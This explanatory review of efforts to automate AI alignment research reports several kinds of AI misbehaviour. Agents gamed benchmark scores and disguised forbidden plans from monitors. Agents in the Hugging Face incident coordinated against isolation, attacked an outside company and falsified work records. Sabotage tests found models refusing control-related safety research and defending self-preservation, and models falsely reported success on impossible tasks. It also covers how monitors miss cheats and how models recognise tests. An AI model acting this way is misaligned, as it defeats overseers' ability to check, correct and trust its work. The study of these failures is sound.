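The study covered only two questions, so it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail. If agents could produce an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, the collaborators' median forecast, they would still fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

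The comparison also disadvantages the agents in some ways. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. No person tried to answer either question in six days, so the agents were judged against months of expert work. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had got nowhere, which may have pushed them towards sweeping negative conclusions. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These problems would matter more if the papers had been borderline, but even the agents' own reviewer rejected them.

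### OpenAI's "automated research intern"

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had met the goal. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

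The claim is consistent with the papers' rejection. The agents in the shadow evaluations could do an intern's work, but they failed at setting priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's definition still leaves those tasks to its researchers.

OpenAI also reported that over half of its agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure covers six months during which success rates were generally rising, so it may overstate how much help the latest agents need. The data do not distinguish brief corrections from interventions that saved a failing task. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Open-ended questions are the most likely to be left out, because it is often unclear whether anyone has answered them.

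By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, because stating a decision takes far fewer words than writing a program, but it fits the company's own description.

### Does human direction help?

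If agents are weak at choosing and refining questions, direction from people ought to help them. Three experiments have tested this, with different results.

Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague research direction, and gave the other team none. The directed team improved faster and ended with a higher score. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

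During development of that study, the researchers tried giving the agents more specific guidance, and the results became much worse. They had Claude write a large pool of detailed ideas for the agents to start from, but the ideas clustered around the same few approaches, and many that sounded well-founded did not work.

In their study of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each started from a human specialist's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The researchers suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but they note that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help at all. Every agent read a survey of the published literature, which contains many human ideas, and agents given a specialist's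 idea could abandon it after a fair try.

Li, Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report the third experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). They had agents build the benchmark, which people did for the agents in both Anthropic studies. The agent decides what to measure, gathers sources, writes ten tasks with a marking scheme, and supplies a model solution to show that the tasks are possible. Other AI systems then attempt the tasks, and the agent sees their scores and revises the benchmark, up to ten times.

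Low scores should come from demanding tasks, not broken or impossible ones, so AI judges check each version of the benchmark for faults such as unfair marking or sources that the agent cites but never retrieved. The loop builds only on versions that pass.

The researchers varied how much people told the agent. The table shows scores on the best version of a peer-review benchmark, which tests whether an AI system can tell if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 built the benchmark and also attempted it. Nvidia's Nemotron and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played no part in the revisions.

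| Direction from people | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own topic) | 90 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence stating the aim | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Detailed specification and selected sources | 44 | 39 | 66 |

The first row is a single run on a different topic, so the fairer comparison is between the second and third rows. But the third row combines two kinds of help, and some of the gain may come from better source material rather than better instructions. On another benchmark, about research ideas that had already failed, detailed direction lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 91 to 84, a small difference for ten tasks.

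A further test isolated the effect of the instructions. An agent was building a benchmark on bugs that silently spoil a model's training, and after five versions Muse Spark still scored above 92. The researchers then split the run into two copies with the same topic and sources. One continued alone, and the other was instructed to give the solver a job lasting several hours, use complete code files instead of excerpts, and check how the repaired program behaves. Muse Spark scored 88 on the best unaided version and 64 on the best guided one, while Nemotron scored 84 and 49. This too is only one pair of runs, but the instructions were the only deliberate difference.

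The difference in task largely explains why people made so little difference in the ten-failures study and so much in this one. Chen and colleagues varied only where the search began, after people had decided what to fix and how to measure it. A poor start matters little when an agent can see its score and try again, and the agents tried roughly 150 methods. Li and colleagues varied what the benchmark should measure and how, which people had decided in advance for Chen's agents.

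The lack of a score cannot be the whole explanation, because Li's agents had a score to lower. But an agent could not tell from the score whether its topic was too easy or its task files were faulty, since every solver also does well if the answers leak into the files. The agent also had only ten versions in which to find out. More attempts or a stronger agent might have narrowed the gap.

The two Anthropic studies are harder to reconcile with each other, since both gave the agents a score. Vague directions may have helped in the first study because they led the agents to pursue different ideas, whether or not the directions contained any expert insight. In the second, the agents kept improving while the diversity of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. The shared literature survey may have given them enough starting points, or the ten failures may need less exploration. Luck could also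 play a part, because the comparison of directed and undirected agents involved only one team of each kind. A better test would give the same agents vague directions, detailed directions and no directions, on one problem with a reliable score and one without.

### Building AI to work with researchers

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argue that developers should build AI systems specifically to do research with people, which they call *co-improvement*. Developers would create benchmarks for collaboration at every stage of research, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and train models to do well on them. Models became good at programming after developers put a lot of effort into that skill, and Weston and Foerster expect the same to happen with joint research.

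Weston and Foerster argue that co-improvement, in which people and AI systems do research together, would be faster than building AI that improves itself alone, because people and AI systems are currently good at different things. Past advances often needed new data and new methods together, as with the image collection ImageNet and the neural network AlexNet, and researchers tried many approaches that failed before finding such combinations. Weston and Foerster also think co-improvement is safer, since people who take part in each step have more chances to notice a badly specified goal and change course. Their position paper reports no experiments, but the benchmark study by Li and colleagues, which Weston co-wrote, provides some evidence for the claim about speed.

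The obvious objection is that people become the bottleneck. Wen and colleagues want to hand well-specified problems to AI so that scarce human researchers have time for vaguer ones. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to hold back progress. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says that people may have to choose among thousands of machine-written proposals with little time to understand any of them.

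The delay depends on how much of a researcher's time each project needs, as it does with reading machine-written papers. The three instructions in the split run suggest that a little well-timed advice can help a lot, although somebody first had to understand the project well enough to give it.

People can also do some of this work in advance. The Apollo Research post recommends that safety researchers prepare good metrics and write up well-defined projects now, because ideas will matter more once experiments are easy to run. Preparing metrics looks like the better use of their time. In the experiments on direction, human ideas for methods made no measurable difference where a good set of benchmarks existed, whereas detailed specifications of what to measure helped considerably.

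Weston and Foerster's argument about speed may not last, because it depends on AI being too immature to improve itself, and they expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. Once agents can do every stage of research well, waiting for a person will slow them down. The argument about safety does not weaken in the same way. People might then have to accept slower research so that they can steer it, and it would be harder to persuade a company with competitors to do this.

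### Research taste

A common doubt about automated researchers is that they lack *research taste*, the ability to tell which questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are in. Wen and colleagues reply that if taste means only picking directions that turn out well, trying many different directions might work as well. An approach that looks elegant may perform worse than a crude one, and a laboratory with the resources to try both does not need to predict which will work better.

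This reply works quite well for problems with a score. The human specialists in the ten-failures study presumably had taste, yet some designs they submitted without feedback scored zero. Predicting which training method will work seems hard for people as well as models.

Agents can also produce unusual ideas on demand. Chen and colleagues ran two searches in which an AI judge blocked any proposal that was not new enough. On the judge's scale, the winning method's novelty rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks, but only a further test could show whether the novelty was useful. In simulated conversations, the power-seeking method did much better than its ordinary counterpart and the sycophancy method did worse.

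The shadow evaluations are a harder case for the reply. The agents began with varied hypotheses that experts considered sensible, and they had money left for more experiments, but they lacked the judgement to see that a small test on hand-picked data was inconclusive. More cheap experiments would not have helped an agent that drew the wrong conclusion from each one. Diversity can replace taste in choosing what to try if there is a reliable way to sort the results. Without one, an agent also needs taste to interpret experiments and decide which criticisms are fatal.

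Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this weakness a lack of creativity, poor reasoning or a tendency to lock in to an early belief. The distinction affects the remedy. An agent that locks in might improve if a fresh copy, with no memory of the failed attempts, reviewed the project every day, but if the agent lacks judgement, the copy would lack it too. The agents in the study could have started such copies at any time but rarely did.

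### Why conceptual research is harder to train for

Developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming through *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Cotton-Barratt expects conceptual alignment research to be harder to automate because it has no comparable signal of progress. For example, a program cannot check whether a new definition of honesty captures what people care about.

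Developers could optimise for expert ratings, but these are slow to collect and experts often disagree. According to Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in NeurIPS review scores was subjective, and those reviewers were mostly judging papers with experiments. Training on ratings also teaches a model to produce whatever the raters approve of, even when they are wrong.

AI reviewers would be faster. Those in the shadow evaluations correctly rejected work that agents could not improve, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a model better at judging research than producing it could supply the signal for reinforcement learning. But they could not establish that these reviewers were any good, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. AI reviewers would have to pick out the good papers from a mixed set before it made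 sense to train on their verdicts.

Cotton-Barratt suggests several ways to start, including collecting examples of good conceptual work for training, getting more information out of existing research, and building benchmarks of conceptual ability. Building these benchmarks is itself conceptual work, so people would probably have to do much of it at first. Li and colleagues reach a similar point from the experimental side. They think nobody yet knows how to delegate the judgement of which problems are meaningful.

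Researchers can turn some conceptual questions into ones with a score. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of AI systems. The model would receive only what was known about one past generation, and its score would depend on how well it predicted the faults that people later found in the successor. This could help researchers decide which problems to work on before a benchmark exists, at least for failures that develop in the same way as earlier ones.

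Wen and colleagues hope that weak-to-strong training itself will provide a more general solution. Human judgement of conceptual research would act as the weak teacher, often wrong but better than chance, and the student would learn to judge such work better than the people who trained it. But conceptual research has no correct labels for calculating the performance gap recovered, so people would need some other reason to trust the student when it disagreed with them.

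## Cheating and sabotage by the research agent

The agents in the shadow evaluations did poor research, but the experts who read their papers could see the faults. A research agent can also do harm while its results look good. It may game its score, which is called reward hacking. It may also commit *research sabotage*, deliberately spoiling the work while appearing to help, because the research would obstruct its own aims.

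Cheating for a high score and sabotage in pursuit of a hidden long-term aim call for different defences. If an agent is after a high score, researchers can improve the scoring, or set up a test in which cheating would clearly earn a higher score and see whether the agent cheats. An agent with a hidden long-term aim can Turn down that reward to avoid giving itself away. Carlsmith compares the problem to reviewing an employee's work, where a manager needs a different standard for someone trying to make the company fail than for someone angling for a good appraisal. He notes that evaluation in physics or biology has generally not had to withstand much deliberate sabotage, so its good record in those fields offers little reassurance about research done by AI agents.

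### Why a score invites gaming

A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something researchers cannot measure directly. For most methods that a person would think of trying, the score and the real goal rise together. A few odd methods raise the score without advancing the goal, and a longer search is more likely to find one of them. Suppose that one method in a hundred exploits a flaw in the scoring and outscores every honest method. A person who tries five methods at random has about a 5% chance of finding an exploit. Agents that try 150, roughly the number in each search of the ten-failures study, have a 78% chance, and if they find one, an exploit will top the leaderboard.

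Agents can do better than random search. Li and colleagues point out that an agent can often read the evaluation code or infer how the scoring works, even when the scoring runs in a separate environment on data withheld from the agent. The agent can use this knowledge without any bad intention, since it was instructed to raise the score.

Wen and colleagues tried to prevent gaming in their weak-to-strong study, for example by balancing correct and incorrect solutions to the programming problems at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not do well by guessing from difficulty alone. The agents gamed the scoring anyway, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some found accidental patterns in the data. In the maths problems, the most frequent answer was often right, so an agent could pick it without judging any reasoning. Some trained models from many random starting points,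 kept whichever happened to score best and used it to train the next round. Others used the scoring service to work out the correct answers to particular test questions. On the programming problems, agents ran the candidate programs to see whether they worked.

Running a program counted as cheating only because the student was supposed to rely on a weak teacher. In other settings, any good engineer would do the same, so nobody could identify the cheating from the agent's commands without knowing the experiment's purpose.

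When the researchers patched a weakness, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and gamed the score as before. Testing on somewhat different data did not expose the problem. On maths and code, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test problems that were harder or came from another source, presumably because those problems contained the same patterns.

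For this reason, the researchers ran the main search on the chat data, which was harder to game. They recommend that future studies also test agents' ideas on new datasets.

### Thirty-nine cheats in 1,601 methods

The ten-failures study blocked some of these ways of cheating in advance. Its agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not probe the scoring service one answer at a time. Besides the monitors that approved each method beforehand, another monitor searched the complete record of the agents' work, including their written reasoning, after each run. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case in full.

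Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor, and in 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan. Some cases belong to more than one type.

The resubmissions are the mildest kind of cheating, since they exploit only the luck in the scoring. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The attempts to mislead the reviewer are rarer but more troubling, because the agent had recognised a rule and was planning how to defend breaking it. Only one cheating method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well. The researchers did not report any of the 39 as a best method.

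The true number of cheats could be higher because Opus 4.8 reviewed only the records that the monitor had flagged. This review could remove false alarms but not find cases the monitor had missed. The agents also wrote unusually candidly about their attempts to cheat, which made the monitor's task easier. Chen and colleagues accept that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. They warn that an agent more intent on its score could manipulate evaluations, select favourable runs or tamper with the scoring.

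A monitor that works after the fact also cannot prevent cheating. In this study, the main harm was a false leaderboard entry, which the researchers could remove, though other agents might already have copied the entry's code. The researchers could not have undone an action outside the experiment in the same way.

### How much cheating monitors miss

Chen and colleagues could not measure how many cheats their monitor missed, because nobody knew the true number. Li and colleagues built *HackBench* (October 2026), part of their study of human direction, from records in which they know where the cheating is. A monitor reads the full record of an agent's research and has to identify the exact commands that make up the cheat.

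The records come from GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 working as research agents on 13 long machine-learning tasks, one of them based on the weak-to-strong problem. In early trials, the agents rarely cheated when explicitly told not to, and when they did cheat, they did so in only a few ways. The researchers therefore collected 41 records with natural cheats and made another 128 by inserting cheats into real records. GLM-5.2 inserted commands that carried out a chosen type of cheat, such as fabricating results or leaving out unfavourable ones, then altered the later output to match. Two other models checked each insertion, and people settled any disagreements between the models.

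The cheats are hard to find mainly because the records are so long. The median record contains over a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one is a cheat. In the table, *precision* is the share of the commands the monitor flags that are cheats, and *recall* is the share of the cheats that it flags. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low. If a record contains one cheat and the monitor flags that command and one legitimate command, precision is 50%, recall is 100% and F1 is 67%. The researchers calculated each measure for every record and averaged the results.

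| Monitor | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 56.6 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 52.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 57.9 | 50.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 44.7 | 38.4 | 39.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

Claude Opus 4.8 found only 55% of the cheating commands in an average record. The monitor used by Chen and colleagues had an easier task, because it only had to detect that something was wrong in a record, not identify every command involved. It also used a method designed for reading long records in pieces. The 55% figure therefore doesn't mean that Chen and colleagues missed 45% of their cheats.

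HackBench also doesn't measure false alarms on honest work, because every record in it contains a cheat. False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest methods in the ten-failures study would have produced about 78 false alarms, twice the number of confirmed cheats. An AI model screened the records for natural cheats, so the benchmark excludes any that the model did not detect.

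Identifying some cases depends more on scientific judgement than on careful reading. Li and colleagues cite a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which agents stopped training the moment they reached the target. The contest's human maintainer had to separate such brittle gains from real improvements.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents' interest in their own scoring led them to attack an outside company. OpenAI was running many agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

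METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that faults in the benchmark had made impossible to pass honestly. They recognised that the attack lay outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which is hard to explain if each agent was only maximising its own score.

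The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they looked for ways to falsify the records of their work. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. A monitor that reads such records after a run could therefore read a false account.

These figures are approximate because the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and had data that did not capture all of the activity. The agents they were investigating were also taking a hacking test, not doing safety research. But automated safety researchers have a similar incentive whenever they work towards a score, and they too may face tasks that nobody realises are impossible.

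### Testing for sabotage

Sabotage might produce a plausible but wrong result, with no suspicious jump in a score. Evaluators therefore put a model in situations where it has a reason and an opportunity to sabotage the research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models this way: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

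In each scenario, the model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI company and has to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. Another model, running on a modified version of the auditing tool Petri, plays the user and supplies the results of every command. The tasks include writing training data, summarising experiments and choosing a monitor. If the assistant did them badly, the model under study would generally end up less changed, or closer to the assistant's own values.

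The main set of scenarios gave the assistant the strongest motive. It had to work on safety-related aims, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, and the model to be changed was the assistant itself. Four comparison sets removed parts of this motive:

- safety-related research on a different model;
- ordinary research, such as improving mathematics, on the assistant itself;
- the same ordinary research, without the instruction that told the simulating model to look for misalignment;
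- ordinary research without that instruction, on a different model.

The researchers also varied whether the assistant worked alone or with a user, though they ran the ordinary research only with a user.

There was no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI judge flagged a small number of runs, but people reviewed some of these and judged every one they reviewed to be a false alarm. In most of the reviewed runs, the assistant had made a less than ideal choice for sensible reasons.

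Refusals were much more common. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help, depending mostly on the purpose of the research. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the research would change the assistant itself. The models sometimes defended self-preservation as legitimate and sometimes objected that an AI system should not help train itself without proper human approval. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 once refused to help the researchers format descriptions of the scenarios for their report. Unlike sabotage, refusal is visible, so people can assign the work to someone else. It is still an obstacle to automation, because the models objected most to research on making AI systems easier to control.

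### What a clean result shows

The absence of sabotage in a test is reassuring only if the test would have exposed a model inclined to sabotage. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage research when it felt safe. If the test would expose such a model 80% of the time, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 2%. If such a model usually recognises tests and would be exposed only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 9%.

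Souly and colleagues measured this recognition in two ways. They first counted how often a model said, unprompted, that it might be in a test. The early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. Models that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real, so a mention does not prove that the model behaved differently. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

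They also asked the Claude models directly to tell simulated sessions from real coding sessions at AISI. On everyday coding tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, and the models often gave the high stakes as a reason.

Souly and colleagues argue that some of this suspicion may be harmless. If a sensitive task makes a model suspect a test, the same task in a real laboratory should make it suspicious too, and it should behave the same way. This holds only if the model cannot otherwise tell the test from the laboratory. A model that works in a real company for months could gather evidence that a short simulation cannot imitate.

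The study therefore provides some evidence that these four models do not readily sabotage safety research in situations like the ones tested. It cannot rule out that a model would wait to sabotage research until it was confident of not being caught. The models are also older than Opus 4.8, which ran the agents in the ten-failures study, and the researchers expect more capable models to recognise tests more easily. Developers also cannot rely on inspecting the finished work. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage* (November 2026) found that auditors often miss deliberate sabotage in AI-written safety research.

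### Carrying on when agents might be scheming

*Scheming* means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Carlsmith explains why it is a problem even for people who can tell good research from bad. A scheming agent may withhold good work that it could do (*sandbagging*), and skill in judging research will not produce the missing results. It may also manipulate the staff or copy itself out of the company's control. Scheming also makes an agent's success in other fields a poor guide to how well it will do alignment research, because it could do excellent biology and still sabotage the alignment work.

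Carlsmith considers three ways to go ahead regardless. The simplest is to rely on systems that do not scheme. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and he expected the first systems capable of expert alignment research to resemble them if they arrived soon. Such systems might not need the prerequisites for scheming, which include long-term goals and a good understanding of their own situation. The field of alignment has a long-term goal, but an agent could contribute to it by working on one limited task at a time.

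Some people reply that any system able to do serious science at the level of top experts would need those ingredients, and would scheme by default. Carlsmith notes that this implies a strong prediction about how much science systems without them can do. The two Anthropic studies do not settle whether the reply is right, because their agents worked on short experiments towards a given score. A lack of long-term goals also may not be enough to keep an agent honest, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated for days and tried to falsify records to pass a test.

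If capable systems scheme by default, developers could try to detect and prevent it. Carlsmith expects AI labour to help with this well before AI systems can do all of alignment research. But developers may not be able to tell whether they have succeeded. Training that removes the signs of scheming may only teach a model to hide it, and passing a test is weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests. The AI systems that help with this work might also be scheming.

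The remaining possibility is to get useful research out of agents that are scheming. Carlsmith says that this "should scare us", and that the first response should be to look for another plan, such as holding back the development of more capable systems. He thinks it could work only if people can confirm that the research is good and free of sabotage, overcome sandbagging, and close off the agents' other routes to causing harm. Even then, it should last only until the research makes it possible to rule out scheming in later systems.

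This plan depends heavily on checking the finished work, because the agents' good behaviour is no longer evidence that they are reliable. Carlsmith is therefore more hopeful about experiments and mathematics than about conceptual research. HackBench suggests that even experimental work needs better checks than AI monitors now provide, since the best monitor missed over a quarter of the cheating commands in an average record.

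Developers could also combine these approaches by using systems without goals of their own for some of the research and giving agents they suspect of scheming only work that people can check thoroughly. This division works poorly for conceptual research that requires a capable agent, because developers would have to trust the agent on the questions where they are least able to check its answers.

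## How honest AI research could still produce a false safety verdict

Even if the defences against cheating and sabotage work and none of the research agents is scheming, a laboratory could conclude that its next AI system is safe when it isn't. Bowkis and colleagues examine how a laboratory could confidently deploy a dangerous system because the research looks convincing and nobody has noticed the mistakes in it. They set aside cases where a scheming agent sabotages automated alignment research, or where people and agents find no way to align the next system and know that they have failed.

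The argument does not require perfectly honest agents, since an agent that is not scheming may still hack a reward now and then.

### What goes into a safety assessment

Before a laboratory deploys its next system, it needs to combine all the evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, a single estimate of how likely the system is to be scheming. The estimate must be both low and calibrated, which means that about one in a hundred of the systems given a 1% chance of scheming really is scheming.

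The most structured kind of assessment is a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe, in which each claim rests on stated evidence. The nuclear and aerospace industries also use them. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk by a member of AISI's alignment team, describes breaking a broad safety claim into smaller problems that researchers can work on in parallel, using proofs and experiments. For example, the claim that a system will not deceive the staff might rest on three others: that it answered honestly in a wide range of tests, that it behaved the same way when it seemed to be unobserved, and that the tests resemble the work it will do. Researchers can establish the first by counting honest answers, but they have to use judgement to decide whether the tests are similar enough to the work.

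Assessments can also be much looser. Bowkis and colleagues count risk reports, compilations of test results and one person's opinion as assessments, and they suggest that even a survey of a company's research staff can serve as an implicit one. They expect early assessments to rely mostly on experiments in which the model behaved well in many different situations, with some evidence from its internal activity.

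### Judgements that are hard to check

The next premise is that producing such an assessment requires several fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. One is judging the property that matters from an indirect measurement. Besides tests of honesty, researchers use probes that read a model's internal activity, and *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately give a fault so they can study it. Suppose a probe detects 95% of the lies told by a model organism. The experiment doesn't show how well the probe would work on a larger model that may have learned to lie without anyone training it to, so researchers still have to judge that themselves.

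Another such task is combining many pieces of evidence that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues also mention directing the research as a whole, which includes judging whether it is broad enough.

They then argue that errors in these tasks will go unnoticed because people use the same flawed judgement to train the agents and to review their work. If reviewers are too easily impressed by a large number of tests, agents trained on their ratings will learn to run many tests, and the reviewers will approve the work.

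Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and two figures published by AI developers as evidence that models already make errors on complex research. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures are good evidence that models misreport hard work, but weaker evidence for undetected errors, because these errors were caught, on tasks already known to be impossible.

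The last premise is that a laboratory relying on a mistaken safety assessment might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Most other sciences recover from bad judgement by trying again, though recovery is slower in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, but being wrong in the meantime was not dangerous.

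*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* compares the choice of evidence to testing a drug. Giving the drug to a patient is the most direct test, but the patient may die. A petri dish experiment is safe but may not predict what happens in a person. Developers who want an AI system to make money have options between these two extremes. They can let it manage a pretend portfolio, then a real one, then a company, and learn from losses at each stage. It is unclear whether alignment researchers have a similar series of safe, informative steps.

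### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that reviewers will find AI's mistakes harder to catch.

**Optimisation for approval.** Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Suppose a set of papers contains ten arithmetical slips and ten conclusions that go beyond the data, and reviewers catch 90% of the slips but only 20% of the unjustified conclusions. They catch 11 of the 20 errors, or 55%. If training then removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, one slip and eight unjustified conclusions remain. Reviewers now catch about 2.5 of these nine errors, or 28%, so a favourable review is less informative about the errors that remain.

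The number of errors that get past the reviewers also falls in this example, from 9 to 6.5, so concentrating errors where reviewers are weak does not by itself make the research worse. The greater danger is that training also makes bad conclusions more persuasive, and Bowkis and colleagues think errors could become harder to spot over time.

AI agents may make mistakes that human researchers are unlikely to make, and reviewers might therefore not think to look for them. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might name the file *scheming_test.py* and so reveal the test to the model. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent's writing style might reveal the test even if the file had a harmless name. Such mistakes may be easy to correct once somebody notices them.

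**Correlated research.** Copies of one model share parameters, training data and a training process. If developers used a flawed reward model (a model that scores answers during training), the copies will all tend to have the same bias. Ten copies of one agent might all measure honesty the same way, when ten human teams might have used several methods. In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, the agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. However, a reviewer who finds a shared error in one paper knows what to look for in the others.

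AI agents can produce far more papers than people can, and those papers may depend on one another in ways that affect the safety assessment. Ten papers form 45 pairs that a reviewer could check for a shared weakness, while a thousand form 499,500. Reviewers under pressure to read them all are also more likely to miss errors within each paper.

**Arguments people cannot follow.** Agents might argue that a system is safe because its internal activity has a property for which people have no concept. The agents would have learned to recognise this property from patterns in millions of training runs, and people could not tell whether it matters. A commenter on *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* recalls that US Army officers had to trust physicists' calculations about whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Other physicists could check those calculations,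 but if no human expert could follow an argument, the only available reviewers might be AI systems.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude only that, for these reasons, AI research might contain more errors after human review than equivalent human research. They do not measure the size of the difference.

They also expect errors to spread further once agents choose the measures as well as the methods, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that optimises for it. Agents have since begun to choose measures on a small scale, building their own benchmarks in experiments by Li and colleagues.

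### Ten studies with one shared assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is not scheming. All ten rely on the *persona selection model*, roughly the theory that post-training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for this case, but a simple calculation with invented ones shows how much the shared assumption matters.

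Suppose assessors start with a 20% chance that the system is scheming, which is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Each study reports "safe" with probability 0.9 if the system is not scheming and 0.3 if it is. A report of "safe" is therefore three times as likely from a safe system as from a scheming one, and divides the odds of scheming by three. If the studies are independent, ten such reports divide the odds by three ten times:

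odds of scheming = 0.25 × (0.3 / 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.000004

This leaves a chance of about 4 in a million.

Now suppose that all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, the studies cannot detect scheming, and each reports "safe" with probability 0.9 whether the system is scheming or not. There are then two ways for a scheming system to get ten favourable reports. The assumption may be true and all ten studies miss the scheming anyway, which is extremely unlikely, or it may be false:

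probability of ten favourable reports if scheming = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A safe system gets ten favourable reports with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is only ten times the probability for a scheming system. The reports therefore reduce the odds of scheming from 0.25 to 0.025, a chance of about 2.4%. Assessors who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 6,000.

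The table shows how the chance of scheming changes as favourable studies accumulate.

| Favourable studies | If independent | With the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 2.4% |
| 20 | less than one in ten billion | 2.4% |

With the shared assumption, studies after the fifth make almost no difference. An automated laboratory could add hundreds more, and its staff might feel increasingly certain, but the risk would stay the same. The agreement between the studies wouldn't alert anyone either, because ten favourable reports raise the chance that the assumption is false only from 10% to 12%.

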